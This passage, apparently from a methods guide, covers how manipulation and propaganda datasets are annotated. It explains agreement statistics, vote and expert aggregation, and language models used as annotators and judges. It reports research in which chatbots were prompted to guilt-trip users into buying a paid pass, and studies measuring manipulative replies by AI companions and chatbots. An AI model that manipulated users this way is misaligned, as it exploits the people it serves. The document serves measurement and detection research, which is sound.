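ChatbotManip reports both alpha and AC1 for every label. Contro and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B to generate conversations about consumer advice, personal advice, advice to citizens and controversial topics. In one scenario, a chatbot called FamilyPass helps families through airport security. The prompt listed four possible outcomes and instructed the model to steer the user towards a paid fast pass by guilt-tripping, a technique the prompt also defined. The conversation had to last at least ten turns. The model then stated the user's choice and rated its own use of guilt-tripping from 1 to 10.

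Seven people annotated the conversations. All had university degrees and six were aged 25 to 34, which makes them a narrow sample for supporting the researchers' suggestion that detectors can recognise manipulation "as perceived by the general population". The annotators used a seven-point scale to rate how far they agreed that a conversation was manipulative in general and that it contained each of seven techniques. To measure agreement, the researchers had three people rate each of 100 conversations.

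For manipulation in general, alpha was 0.61 and AC1 was 0.80. For emotional blackmail, alpha was only 0.24, while AC1 was 0.76. If both measures came from the same yes-or-no answers, the emotional blackmail scores would imply that annotators saw it about 14% of the time and that 82% of pairs agreed, mostly that it was absent.

The gaslighting result rules out that simple reading. Its AC1 is lower than its alpha, which can't happen to any noticeable extent when both are calculated from the same yes-or-no answers. The AC1 baseline, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is never above 0.5, and the alpha baseline is never below 0.5 apart from a small-sample correction, which with 300 answers could put alpha ahead by only about 0.003. The researchers must have calculated the two scores on different forms of the data, but they don't say which. They may have used the seven-point ratings for alpha and yes-or-no labels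 made from those ratings for AC1. Ratings of 3 and 4 would then count as a near match for alpha but a full disagreement for AC1.

Contro and colleagues list gaslighting and guilt-tripping as the techniques with especially low agreement. They don't name emotional blackmail, despite its alpha of 0.24, so they may have judged agreement by AC1 rather than alpha.

The cut-off between "yes" and "no" is also unclear. To train detectors, the researchers labelled a technique as present if its average rating was at least 4, which they describe as "agreed or strongly agreed". That would fit a five-point scale. On a seven-point scale numbered from 1 to 7, 4 is the neutral midpoint, so a conversation would count as manipulative even if every annotator was undecided. If the scale ran from 0 to 6, 4 would mean mild agreement. The paper doesn't give the numbering, so anyone who uses the dataset should check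 it in the released ratings and try a higher cut-off.

#### Detector scores

The researchers tested large models without training them and trained smaller ones on four fifths of the data at a time, testing them on the rest. The best large model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an overall F1 of 0.62, a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.68. A small model that combines BERT with a BiLSTM network reached an overall F1 of 0.61. The table gives their F1 scores for each label.

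| Label | What the chatbot does | Gemini 2.5 Pro | BERT + BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer pressure | Suggests that friends will think less of a user who refuses | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Reciprocity pressure | Does a small favour before making a request | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Gaslighting | Makes the user doubt their own judgement | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Guilt-tripping | Makes the user feel guilty for refusing | 0.61 | 0.67 |
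| Emotional blackmail | Threatens to sulk, withdraw friendship or punish a refusal in some other way | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Fear enhancement | Dwells on something the user fears and intensifies the fear | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Negging | Makes the user feel bad about themselves and offers the request as a remedy | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Manipulation in general | – | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The overall score is an average that includes the last row, manipulation in general. Over the seven techniques alone, both models average 0.57, so Gemini's lead comes entirely from that row. The abstract of the 2026 version, listed on Civic and Responsible AI's *AI oversight* page, now states that large untrained models perform best. The 2025 scores only partly support this. Gemini beat the small model on manipulation in general, peer pressure and reciprocity pressure, but did worse on the other five techniques.

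Agreement between annotators is a poor guide to how well a detector will do. Annotators had low agreement on gaslighting, yet the small model detected it better than any other technique. This may be because gaslighting was common in the data, since a high F1 is easier to reach for a common label. Gemini found 91% of the fear enhancement cases, but more than half of its flags for that technique were wrong. Contro and colleagues conclude that none of these detectors is ready for real oversight, because false alarms would outnumber correct flags in a large volume of conversations.

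### Measuring agreement on spans

Kappa needs a fixed set of items, such as 100 comments, but annotators who mark spans also decide what the items are. James describes a common solution: treat one person's spans as correct and calculate the F1 of the other's. If only exact matches count, a difference of one word is as bad as missing the span.

Gamma, which Mathet and colleagues introduced in 2015, gives partial credit for near matches and corrects for chance. Suppose two annotators mark the water comment like this:

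| Technique | First annotator | Second annotator | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | "your children will be drinking poison by summer" (42–89) | "drinking poison by summer" (64–89) | 0.09 |
| False urgency | Nothing | "Sign now" (29–37) | 1 |

1. A program pairs the spans in the way that gives the lowest total cost. It can also leave a span unpaired, at a cost of 1.
2. For each pair, it adds the distance between the starts to the distance between the ends and divides by the combined length of the spans. Here that is (22 + 0) / (47 + 25) = 0.31. It squares the result, so that small boundary differences cost little, and gets 0.09. A different technique label would add 1.
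3. It places random spans of similar number and length in the text many times and calculates their average cost. Suppose this is 2.2.
4. Gamma is 1 minus the actual cost divided by the random cost: 1 − 1.09 / 2.2 = 0.50.

If the second annotator had marked "drinking poison by summer" as loaded language, the observed disorder would rise to 2.09 and gamma would fall to 0.05, assuming the disorder expected by chance stayed the same. A version of gamma that ignores the technique labels would stay at 0.50. Comparing the two versions shows whether annotators marked different words or gave the same words different labels.

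#### The 2019 propaganda corpus

Da San Martino and colleagues chose gamma to measure agreement on their 451 news articles because it can handle overlapping spans, such as an insult inside a passage that casts doubt on someone. They hired professional annotators because early experiments showed that ordinary annotators were unlikely to recognise propaganda for views they shared. After poor agreement in the pilot, they set up two teams, each with two annotators and a consolidator, and each team covered about 220 articles. The annotators looked for the 18 techniques independently, then discussed every span with the consolidator to settle the final labels. The work took 395 hours.

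| Gamma | Spans only | Spans and techniques |
|---|---|---|
| First team, between its two annotators | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Second team, between its two annotators | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| First team, each annotator against the final labels | 0.58 and 0.74 | 0.54 and 0.72 |
| Second team, each annotator against the final labels | 0.76 and 0.42 | 0.74 and 0.39 |

The researchers write that the values were much higher after the discussions. But the last two rows compare each annotator's work with final labels based partly on that work, so they don't show that the annotators would agree better on new articles.

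As in the pilot, most of the disagreement was about whether there was anything to mark, since the technique labels lower gamma by only 0.06 in the first two rows. Annotators made 11,122 marks that their partners did not, and the teams kept 5,921 of these (53%). The finished corpus has 7,485 spans, so if these counts are comparable, only one of the two annotators had marked about four in five of the final spans. A single annotator would have produced a much less complete dataset, and both members of each pair probably missed some of the same spans.

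The share of solo marks that survived the discussion ranged from 31% for one annotator to 70% for another. Gamma is a single score for a pair of annotators, so it can hide the fact that one contributes far more correct labels than the other. A team can find this out only by comparing each annotator's labels with the final ones.

### Comparing people who labelled different texts

In a large project, most pairs of annotators never label the same text. Stefanovitch and Piskorski (2023), in *Holistic Inter-Annotator Agreement and Corpus Coherence Estimation*, faced this problem in the European Commission project described in the previous section, where about 40 people marked 23 techniques in roughly 1,600 news articles in six languages. They could calculate alpha only for annotators who shared articles, so they couldn't use it to compare a Polish annotator with an Italian one. Annotators who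 did share articles had an alpha of 0.342, well below the recommended 0.667. The two who later became curators reached 0.588 with each other.

Their solution, Holistic IAA (inter-annotator agreement), compares the labels that people gave to similar wording in different articles:

1. A language model called LASER turns every marked span into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Spans with similar meanings get similar numbers, even across languages.
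2. A program finds pairs of spans by different annotators whose similarity is above a threshold. It can also require the two spans to have similar lengths.
3. The score is the share of these pairs in which both spans have the same technique label.

For example, one annotator labelled the Italian "fassisti" (a misspelling of "fascists") as loaded language and another labelled the Polish "faszystą" ("fascist") as name-calling, which would count as a disagreement.

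To test Holistic IAA, Stefanovitch and Piskorski ranked each annotator's colleagues by how closely they agreed with that annotator, once using Cohen's kappa and once using Holistic IAA. When Holistic IAA used the same articles as kappa, the rankings had a correlation of 0.80 on Kendall's tau, a measure of how similar two rankings are. When it used only articles that the two annotators had not both labelled, which is the situation it was designed for, the correlation was 0.20, too weak to judge individual annotators by. Both results come from only ten comparisons, with the settings used in the rest of the study.

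Holistic IAA is more useful for finding inconsistent labels. The researchers checked 502 pairs that it flagged as conflicts. In 123 pairs the spans had practically the same meaning, and in 142 they were close enough for a curator to review, so 53% of the flags were worthwhile. The score also rose from 0.567 to 0.574 after curators compared labels across articles to label similar spans consistently. For attacks on reputation and manipulative wording, they had time to do this only in German and Polish.

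Holistic IAA does not correct for chance. Loaded language and name-calling make up nearly half of the spans, so many pairs match only because these labels are common. Leaving out these two techniques lowers the score from 0.567 to 0.323. Holistic IAA also can't detect techniques that annotators missed, because it uses only spans that somebody marked.

#### Which techniques were hard

In a separate analysis, Stefanovitch and Piskorski counted how often two annotators gave different labels to spans they had marked in the same place, with lengths within 10% of each other. They repeated the count among the half of the annotators with the highest average kappa and among the other half.

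| Technique | All annotators | Stronger half | Weaker half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to hypocrisy | 2.5% | 3.3% | 11.1% |
| Loaded language | 4.2% | 4.8% | 8.9% |
| Name-calling | 8.1% | 9.6% | 31.5% |
| False dilemma | 40.0% | 15.4% | 100% |
| Casting doubt | 42.6% | 28.6% | 45.6% |
| Repetition | 44.4% | 66.7% | 40.0% |
| Whataboutism | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Red herring | 50.0% | 60.0% | 100% |

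The weaker half of the annotators always disagreed about false dilemmas, while the stronger half rarely did, so more training would probably help. Even the stronger half struggled with repetition, which the researchers blame on a definition that covers two very different kinds of repetition. Several of the round figures probably come from only a few spans, so small differences between rows mean little.

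The low disagreement figures for loaded language and name-calling show only that when two annotators marked the same span, they usually gave it the same label. Annotators may still overlook these techniques, as the meme annotators in the previous section did. Disagreement also didn't always predict detector performance. Casting doubt had high disagreement but was among the techniques that detectors identified best. Stefanovitch and Piskorski attribute the disagreement to casting doubt often being part of another technique.

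### Why published figures can't be ranked

*SELF-PERCEPT* introduces MultiManip, a dataset of 220 reality-show dialogues, about half of them manipulative. Five students labelled each dialogue. They found anger and shaming fairly easy to identify, but found accusation, denial and feigned innocence hard.

For *CLAIM*, Sheshanarayana, Magar and colleagues (2025) collected 1,063 courtroom dialogues, some from television court shows. The four researchers labelled the dialogues themselves, then measured their agreement on 100 of them. In *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Code-Switched Social Media Text*, Salman, Hanif and colleagues (2023) had two annotators mark 20 propaganda techniques in 1,030 posts that mix English with Urdu written in Latin script. The annotators first trained on English examples, compared their answers and discussed them with an expert.

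| Source | Unit and question | Annotators | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* | Chatbot's reply to a goodbye: manipulation | 2 | Alpha | 0.91 to 1, depending on the app |
| Contro and colleagues | Chatbot conversation: manipulation in general | 3 per conversation, from 7 | Alpha; AC1 | 0.61; 0.80 |
| Kong and colleagues | Reddit comment: rational persuasion or manipulation | 2 | Cohen's kappa | 0.69 to 0.71 |
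| Sheshanarayana and colleagues | Courtroom dialogue: manipulation | 4 | Cohen's kappa | 0.68 |
| Sheshanarayana and colleagues | Courtroom dialogue: techniques | 4 | Alpha | 0.41 |
| Wang and colleagues | Film dialogue: manipulation | 3 per dialogue, from 17 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.596 |
| *SELF-PERCEPT* | Reality-show dialogue: manipulation labels | 5 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.429 |
| Salman and colleagues | Spans in social media posts: techniques | 2 | Alpha | 0.76 |
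| Stefanovitch and Piskorski | Spans in news: techniques | At least 2 per article, from about 40 | Alpha | 0.342 |
| Da San Martino and colleagues | Spans in news: techniques | 2 per article | Gamma | 0.24 and 0.28 |

The agreement scores in the table for Salman and colleagues and for Da San Martino and colleagues aren't directly comparable, although the first is about three times the second. Alpha and gamma have different baselines, and finding a technique in a long article is harder than finding one in a short post. Salman and colleagues' annotators also compared and reconciled their answers on each post before it entered the dataset, and it is unclear from the paper whether the 0.76 measures agreement before or after they did so.

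Even two scores on the same measure can be hard to compare. The film and reality-show dialogues both have Fleiss' kappa scores, but about 70% of the film dialogues are manipulative, compared with half of the reality-show dialogues, and this changes the agreement expected by chance. The courtroom annotators' alpha of 0.41 for techniques covers only dialogues they had already called manipulative, so it leaves out those where they couldn't agree on whether there was manipulation. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, and Sheshanarayana and colleagues don't explain how they calculated it for four.

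Flourish, the app in the first row, has a perfect alpha and no manipulative replies. If both raters labelled every reply "not manipulative", the expected disagreement was zero and alpha was undefined, because the formula divides by expected disagreement. The researchers or their software presumably recorded complete agreement as 1. That score doesn't show that the raters would recognise a manipulative reply from Flourish.

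An agreement score is most useful for comparisons within a project. For example, a team can compare scores from before and after a change to the guidelines, using the same annotators and the same measure, if the new texts contain a similar share of manipulation.

### What the scores reveal about labels and annotators

High agreement shows that annotators applied the labels consistently, but the labels may still be wrong. Bassi and colleagues found no reliable link between agreement and correctness in their meme project. High agreement is also less impressive if the team dropped the difficult texts first, as Sheshanarayana and colleagues did by keeping only dialogues with a majority answer.

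Low agreement means that another annotator might well have labelled the texts differently, but it doesn't explain why. Manipulation is partly a matter of opinion, but in the Commission project, Stefanovitch and Piskorski concluded from their meetings with annotators that most disagreements came from not following the written definitions. Some annotators, for instance, didn't realise that an appeal to popularity can also involve pointing out how unpopular an idea is. For loaded language and name-calling, however, the researchers found some real differences in perception, which they link to culture.

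A team can look for the cause of disagreement in the individual answers. If one annotator disagrees with all the others, that person probably needs more training. If everybody disagrees about one technique, the team should check that technique's definition. If the annotators have followed a clear definition and still disagree after rereading a text, the text may support more than one reading.

#### Reporting agreement for each technique

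An overall agreement score can hide a technique on which annotators hardly agree. In the invented example below, two annotators check 1,000 texts for two techniques, and their disagreements are evenly split.

| | Loaded language | False urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Both marked it | 450 | 5 |
| Only one marked it | 100 | 30 |
| Neither marked it | 450 | 965 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 97% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
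| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

Pooling loaded language and false urgency into one Fleiss-type score gives a respectable-looking 0.76. Menzner and Leidner show that the score is this high because each technique counts in proportion to 2*p*(1 − *p*), which gives loaded language almost 13 times the weight of false urgency. AC1 gives more weight to rare techniques, and its pooled score is 0.91. A user could not tell from either score that the annotators agreed on only five of the 35 texts in which at least one of them saw false urgency.

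Raw agreement on a long list of techniques is even less informative, because every technique that neither annotator chose counts as agreement. In an example from Menzner and Leidner, three people labelled a news sentence using a list of 31 types of bias. One person chose two types that neither of the others chose, and the average raw agreement was still 0.89.

The most useful figures to publish for every technique are therefore those in the first three rows of the table, which give the number of texts marked by both annotators, by only one and by neither. Readers can use these counts to calculate raw agreement, AC1 and a pooled kappa. Splitting the middle row by annotator would also let them calculate Cohen's kappa and see whether one person marked the technique much more often than the other.

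## Settling final labels with votes, experts and language models

Suppose five annotators judge this comment about the new water supplier:

"Every other parent on Mill Lane has signed. What will you tell your children?"

The comment is correct that the other parents have signed, but five annotators disagree about how to label it. Three call it manipulation because it shames the reader into following the neighbours. Two call it rational persuasion because the neighbours' decision is worth knowing and the question is fair. The team has to combine their five answers into one final label.

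| Rule | What the dataset records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Manipulation | The two dissenting answers |
| Unanimity | Nothing, because the team drops the comment | The comment |
| Expert decision | Whichever label the expert chooses | The five answers, unless the team keeps them too |
| Stored proportion | 0.6 | Who gave which answer |

With five annotators and two labels, a vote always has a winner, however divided opinion is. If 40% of all suitable annotators would call a comment manipulation, a majority of a random panel of five would still do so 32% of the time. A stored proportion of 0.6, or three votes out of five, is therefore only a rough estimate of how a larger group would answer. It's also less useful than the separate answers. In a dataset like IMPACTeen, with one annotator from each of five groups, you couldn't tell from the proportion whether the teenager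 was one of the three who chose manipulation.

### How the rule changes size and difficulty

In an invented example, five annotators label 1,000 texts. They all agree on 600, split four to one on 250 and three to two on 150. A detector matches the majority label on 95% of the unanimous texts, 80% of the four-to-one texts and 60% of the three-to-two texts.

| Rule | Texts kept | Detector's accuracy |
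|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1,000 | 86% |
| At least four of five agree | 850 | 91% |
| Unanimity | 600 | 95% |
| Expert settles the three-to-two texts and overturns 50 majorities | 1,000 | 81% to 91%, depending on which 50 |
| All answers kept, detector compared with each annotator | 1,000 | 82%, where the highest possible is 89% |

The detector is the same in every row. It scores best under unanimity because that rule removes the texts it most often gets wrong, and testing on MentalManip's unanimous subset would have the same effect. A team that wants clean examples can leave texts that annotators disagreed on out of training, but it should keep them in the test set because moderators will encounter such texts too.

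Voting suits the safety label better than the technique labels, because annotators often overlook techniques. In the 2019 propaganda corpus, about four in five of the final spans had been marked by only one of the two annotators. Requiring both to mark a span would have discarded all of these. Someone has to review each span that only one annotator marked and decide whether the other disagreed or just missed it.

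### Keeping disagreement as data

If both readings of the Mill Lane comment are reasonable, the single label "manipulation" leaves one of them out and penalises a detector for giving the answer that two of five people gave.

*Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025) presents FAINA, a dataset built on this principle from 1,440 Italian tweets about migration, climate change and public health. Two experts labelled spans of text with 20 types of fallacy. Many of these types, such as loaded language and red herring, also appear on the propaganda lists. The work took about 380 hours.

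The experts labelled the tweets in five rounds of 60, 120, 180, 360 and 720. After each round, they discussed every span where their boundaries or labels differed. They corrected mistakes and lapses of attention, but each expert kept their own labels when both readings were still defensible. The dataset contains both experts' complete sets of labels, 11,064 spans in all.

After the discussions, gamma was 0.62 for the spans alone and 0.54 for spans with their labels. The discussions changed less in later rounds but never removed the disagreement, and agreement on spans settled between 0.6 and 0.7 in each round. Ramponi and colleagues take this to confirm that annotators can resolve only part of the variation. Agreement was also much higher for some fallacies than for others, at 0.71 for doubt and for slogans but 0.37 for vagueness and 0.34 for cherry picking, the selective use of evidence.

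To score a detector, the researchers compare its output with each expert's labels separately and average the two results. This treats the experts as equally reliable, but no detector can score 1 when they disagree. Suppose each expert marks 100 spans and 60 of them are identical. A detector that reported exactly the first expert's spans would have an F1 of 1.00 against the first expert and 0.60 against the second, an average of 0.80. A detector that reported all 140 spans marked by either expert would average 0.83, the highest score possible if only exact matches count. A paper that uses this method should report that maximum, or readers will compare its scores with 1.

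The method depends on the two experts being able to tell a mistake from a different reading. They judged their own work, so a stubborn annotator could defend a mistake as an interpretation. Two people are also too few to show how common a reading is. One expert marked 147 false analogies and the other 92, and a third might have marked 60 or 200. Ramponi and colleagues acknowledge that more annotators would have added perspectives, but they chose two experts for reliability.

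### When the guidelines define the right answer

Some disagreements between annotators have a right answer. For example, the entry for false urgency in an earlier section excludes texts that give a real reason for the deadline. If three of five annotators forget this and label "The council votes on Friday, so the clerk needs your signature by Thursday noon" as false urgency, the majority is wrong, and an expert who knows the guidelines should overrule them. Storing the share of votes, 0.6, would treat their mistake as a difference of opinion.

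In the European Commission's news project, most disagreements arose because annotators didn't follow the definitions, so a team that keeps every disagreement will mostly keep errors. Moderators also need one answer for each post, because they either remove it or leave it up.

In *A dataset for detecting emotional manipulation techniques in Lithuanian text* (Butkienė, Šukys and colleagues, 2026), four experts each labelled all 1,000 comments, most from news sites, for 14 techniques. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.59 overall, ranging from 0.69 for expressions of support to 0.23 for *reductio ad Hitlerum*. After each batch, they compared labels in pairs and then settled the final ones in a group discussion. Whenever they changed the guidelines, they went back over the comments they had already finished.

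Some of their decisions show what a consensus can and can't settle:

- A Lithuanian proverb warns that a pig let into church will climb onto the altar. It means that some people take advantage of any favour, so the team usually didn't count the animals in such proverbs as name-calling. This is a matter of knowing the language, and one answer is enough.
- A commenter wrote that a politician "works for Moscow, not for his constituents". The team labelled this an appeal to fear because of Lithuania's position next to Russia, but conceded that it could be a plain accusation. A reader elsewhere might well choose the second reading, and the final label doesn't show that the team considered it.

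The same team also tried to label the emotion each comment was meant to evoke. For "migrants are thieves and terrorists", annotators could choose fear, distrust or anger. Annotators disagreed so much that the team dropped these labels from the dataset. Ramponi and colleagues might have kept them, since a comment can plausibly evoke all three emotions.

A team can separate the two kinds of disagreement by asking annotators for their reasons. If someone's reason contradicts the guidelines, the team corrects the label. If both reasons fit the guidelines, it keeps both answers, because nobody can recover them from a dataset that contains only the majority label. The team can still publish a majority label for users who need one. Platforms can also choose their own cut-offs, such as attaching a warning when 60% of annotators label a post harmful and removing it only when all of them do.

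### Automatic labels before language models

Teams that couldn't afford human annotators used to rely on weak labels, which a program assigns by a rule of thumb. *HQP* (Maarouf, Bär and colleagues, 2023) compared such labels with human ones on 30,000 English tweets about Russia's war on Ukraine.

They gave a tweet the weak label "propaganda" if someone had replied to it or quoted it with words such as "Russian" and "propaganda". For the human labels, two online workers judged each tweet. If the workers disagreed, the researchers gave the tweet to one of their 25 best annotators, which amounts to a majority vote of three. The researchers also labelled ten tweets in every batch of 100. If a worker got more than two of the ten wrong, or the two workers' kappa was 0.4 or lower, the researchers had the batch labelled again. This happened to 7.5% of the batch annotations.

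The weak and human labels overlapped by only about 41%. People judged 4,610 of the tweets to be propaganda, so if "overlap" means the share of tweets given the same label by both methods, a program that labelled every tweet as not propaganda would have matched the human labels 85% of the time. Many of the tweets that drew an accusation just discussed the war.

Maarouf and colleagues then trained detectors on each kind of label and tested them on human-labelled tweets. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random propaganda tweet above a random harmless one, which is 50% for guessing.

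| Training labels | AUC |
|---|---|
| Weak labels | 64% |
| A small sample of human labels, with a method designed for few examples | 80% |
| The full set of human labels | 92% |

The test somewhat favours the human labels because the training and test labels came from the same guidelines, so a detector trained on them also learns HQP's own definition of propaganda. Still, training on a small number of human labels beat training on a large number of bad automatic ones by 16 points. The comparison is partly dated because the automatic labels came from a keyword rule, whereas a team today would give the guidelines to a language model.

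### Turning guidelines into a prompt

A language model used as an annotator needs the same preparation as a human one. The team writes the model's prompt from the guidelines, compares the model's labels with a human-labelled sample, checks the labels for each technique separately and keeps the model version fixed.

Butkienė, Šukys and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs for Pre-Annotation of Emotional Manipulation Techniques*, tested how much the prompt matters. They wanted to know whether OpenAI's GPT-4.1 could draft labels for people to correct, and compared its output with the experts' final labels on the 1,000 Lithuanian comments. They tried four kinds of prompt:

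| What the prompt contained | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The task and the output format | The model made up its own names for techniques |
| Lists of techniques and emotions | It still used some names that weren't on the list, and it missed many spans |
| One technique at a time, with its definition and a list of emotions | It found most spans but marked many harmless ones |
| One technique at a time, with its definition and conditions for each span | It marked fewer harmless spans but missed more real ones for several techniques |

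The last kind of prompt is closest to a full guideline entry. For the technique "doubt", for example, the model had to reject a passage unless it both implied that something was questionable and aimed to make others doubt it. For flag-waving, prompts of this kind raised precision from about 0.27 to 0.55 but lowered recall from 0.52 to 0.26. The researchers changed several things between prompts, so the conditions may not be the only cause of these differences.

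The model also altered the words it was supposed to copy. It corrected grammar, joined separate phrases and sometimes gave an explanation instead of a quotation. The researchers had to write a program that searched each comment for the closest matching passage.

#### Results for each technique

The table shows how much work GPT-4.1 would have saved with the last kind of prompt. Each row covers one technique and includes all the spans that the experts or the model marked for it.

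| Technique | Exact match | Boundaries need correcting | Delete or probably delete | Model missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reductio ad Hitlerum* | 40% | 32% | 15% | 12% |
| Labelling | 30% | 13% | 51% | 6% |
| Loaded language | 16% | 27% | 35% | 22% |
| Appeal to fear | 11% | 14% | 25% | 50% |
| Slogans | 8% | 5% | 85% | 2% |

An annotator who only corrected the model's draft would miss about two thirds of the appeals to fear that the experts had marked. For slogans, the annotator would spend most of the time deleting the model's labels. Only the prompt for *reductio ad Hitlerum* was good enough by the researchers' own measure of usefulness. They conclude that the models they tested are not ready to draft labels for Lithuanian.

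*Reductio ad Hitlerum* was also the technique the experts had agreed on least before their discussions. Perhaps the discussions produced a simple rule that the model could follow, since a comparison with Hitler or Stalin usually names one of them. But the dataset has only 55 such spans, so the result could be partly luck.

*Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* proposes model assistance partly to address low agreement between annotators, but some of the extra agreement may arise only because annotators follow the same draft labels from the model. A team can check for this by having people label a random sample without seeing the draft labels.

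#### Versions and repeated runs

Butkienė and colleagues ran most prompts five times. Even at temperature 0, which should make a model's output most predictable, a single run left out 21% to 38% of the different spans that the five runs produced in total. At temperature 1, it left out 48% to 63%. A team should therefore run its prompt several times on a sample before relying on a single run for the whole collection.

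Changing the model also made a large difference. Averaged over the 14 techniques, F1 was 0.485 for GPT-4.1 and 0.351 for the newer GPT-5.4. This doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is a worse annotator in general, because the researchers had refined the prompts on GPT-4.1 using the same comments, and with only 14 techniques the difference wasn't statistically significant. But if a provider replaced one model with the other halfway through labelling, the dataset would be labelled to two different standards.

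The dataset should include the language model's exact version, the date, the prompt, the settings and the raw output, because the provider may later withdraw the model. Butkienė and colleagues published all 30 prompts and the output of every GPT-4.1 run. They kept the experts' labels in separate folders, so users are unlikely to confuse them with the model's output.

### A judge checked on 53 responses

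Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, used a model annotator on a much larger scale to study which persuasion techniques chatbots use when nobody has asked them to persuade. They simulated 6,000 conversations from 40 Reddit posts, with five models as the chatbot and 15 styles of user. In half of the conversations, they prompted the chatbot to be persuasive. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled the chatbot's turns with up to three techniques each, from a list of 40.

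Of 7,657 chatbot turns generated without the instruction to persuade, 7,654 received at least one label. The most common label was logical appeal, in 69% of turns, followed by framing, in 34%. Among 372 human comments on the same Reddit posts, only 63% received at least one label.

To prepare a test for the judge, two experts labelled 53 chatbot responses and discussed their disagreements. Poungpeth and colleagues report that agreement between the experts had a kappa of 0.847 when all techniques were pooled and 0.597 when every technique counted equally. Neither figure measures how well the judge labels responses.

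In tests reported in an appendix, Gemini, the judge, scored 98.1% on "accuracy@3" and 58.3% on "precision@3". The paper doesn't define these measures, but 98.1% is 52 of 53, so the first is probably the share of responses in which at least one of the judge's labels was right. If the second is the share of the judge's labels that were right, about four in ten were wrong. That error rate is high, even though the researchers counted a label as right if either expert had chosen it. They had also picked the best of 18 combinations of model, prompt and temperature, apparently on the same responses, so the judge may do worse on new ones.

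The validation gives some support to the finding that chatbots mostly argue by giving reasons, since logical appeal was twice as common as any other technique. It is too small to support figures for rare techniques. At three labels each, 53 responses yield at most 159 labels for 40 techniques, and logical appeal and framing would account for about a third of them.

It also doesn't establish that practically every chatbot turn is persuasive. To test that, the researchers would have needed many responses in which the experts found no persuasion, to see how often the judge found some anyway. All three worked examples in the judge's prompt contain persuasion techniques, which may have biased it towards finding one every time. One example labels an explanation of how nicotine gum works as a logical appeal, a definition so broad that almost any helpful answer would count as persuasion.

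The comparison with people is even weaker, because Poungpeth and colleagues used a different temperature for the Reddit comments and accuracy@3 there was only 73.3%. Some of the gap between chatbots and people may come from techniques that the judge missed in the comments.

### A judge checked by correlation

*CogManip* used GPT-4o to score 13,000 simulated dialogues from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies. The main evidence for using it as a judge is a correlation of 0.459 between its scores and people's rescaled total scores on 1,680 of the dialogues.

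That correlation shows that dialogues the judge scored higher also tended to get higher scores from people. It is reported without a measure of how well the people agreed with each other, although two of them scored every dialogue. Their agreement matters because noisy human scores lower the correlation. If two annotators' scores correlated at 0.5, even a perfect judge could reach only about 0.71 with either of them. A correlation of 0.459 would then be mediocre, but it would be poor if the annotators correlated at 0.9.

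The total also doesn't show which strategies the judge recognised. If a person gave a dialogue 20 points for emotional blackmail and the judge gave it 20 for flattery, they would appear to agree. The judge never reported two strategies, fact denial and doubling down on an error, in any of the 13,000 dialogues. *CogManip* suggests that safety training has suppressed them, but the judge may have missed them. The human scores for these two strategies would help show which explanation is right.

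The judge's prompt probably raised the scores as well. It instructs the judge to identify as many strategies as possible in each turn, to treat "one extra empathetic sentence" as a possible sign of manipulation and not to give a 0 lightly. The absolute scores are therefore hard to interpret. An average above 30, which *CogManip* treats as severe, might be much lower under a more cautious prompt.

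The judge can be less accurate when ranking models than when labelling single dialogues, because random errors largely cancel out over 1,000 dialogues per model, but errors that favour one model's style remain. *CogManip* has the data to check for this bias, since every annotator scored dialogues from the same six models. If people and the judge ranked the six models in the same order, that would support the ranking better than a correlation across single dialogues.

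### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

A judge that makes mistakes can still give a good estimate of how common manipulation is, provided the team knows how often it makes them. Two numbers are needed. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of harmless texts that the judge leaves unflagged. Rearranging the formula for the measured share from the Pinterest example gives

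true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge flags 12% of texts, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The estimated true share is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. The counts for 10,000 texts show why:

| | Manipulative | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 747 | 453 | 1,200 |
| Not flagged | 186 | 8,614 | 8,800 |
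| Total | 933 | 9,067 | 10,000 |

The false alarms outnumber the misses, so the uncorrected 12% is too high. The correction fixes the total but not the individual labels, because it doesn't show which 453 of the 1,200 flags are wrong.

When manipulation is rare, the estimate depends heavily on specificity. If the team measured specificity on 200 harmless texts, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way, so the estimated share could range from 5.6% (at a specificity of 0.92) to 12.8% (at 0.98). The team should therefore label many more harmless texts. These also have to resemble the texts it wants to measure. Google DeepMind's judge, for instance, was much less accurate on hard examples than on clear ones.

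Comparisons between chatbots need separate estimates of the judge's error rates for each chatbot. Suppose two chatbots both manipulate in 9.3% of their messages, but the judge misclassifies the second chatbot's warm tone as flattery, so the judge's specificity is 0.95 for the first and 0.90 for the second. It will flag 12% of the first chatbot's messages and 16.5% of the second's. Applying the same correction to both would still make the second look more manipulative.

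### Testing a model on a similar model's labels

Using a language model to label a test set is risky, because a detector built on a similar model is likely to make the same mistakes, and the test will count them as correct.

Suppose a model labels 1,000 test texts and gets 150 wrong. Detector A, from the same family of models, also gets 150 wrong, including 120 that the labelling model got wrong. Detector B, from a different family, gets 100 wrong, including 15 that the labelling model got wrong.

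| | Accuracy against correct labels | Accuracy against the model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 85% | 94% |
| Detector B | 90% | 78% |

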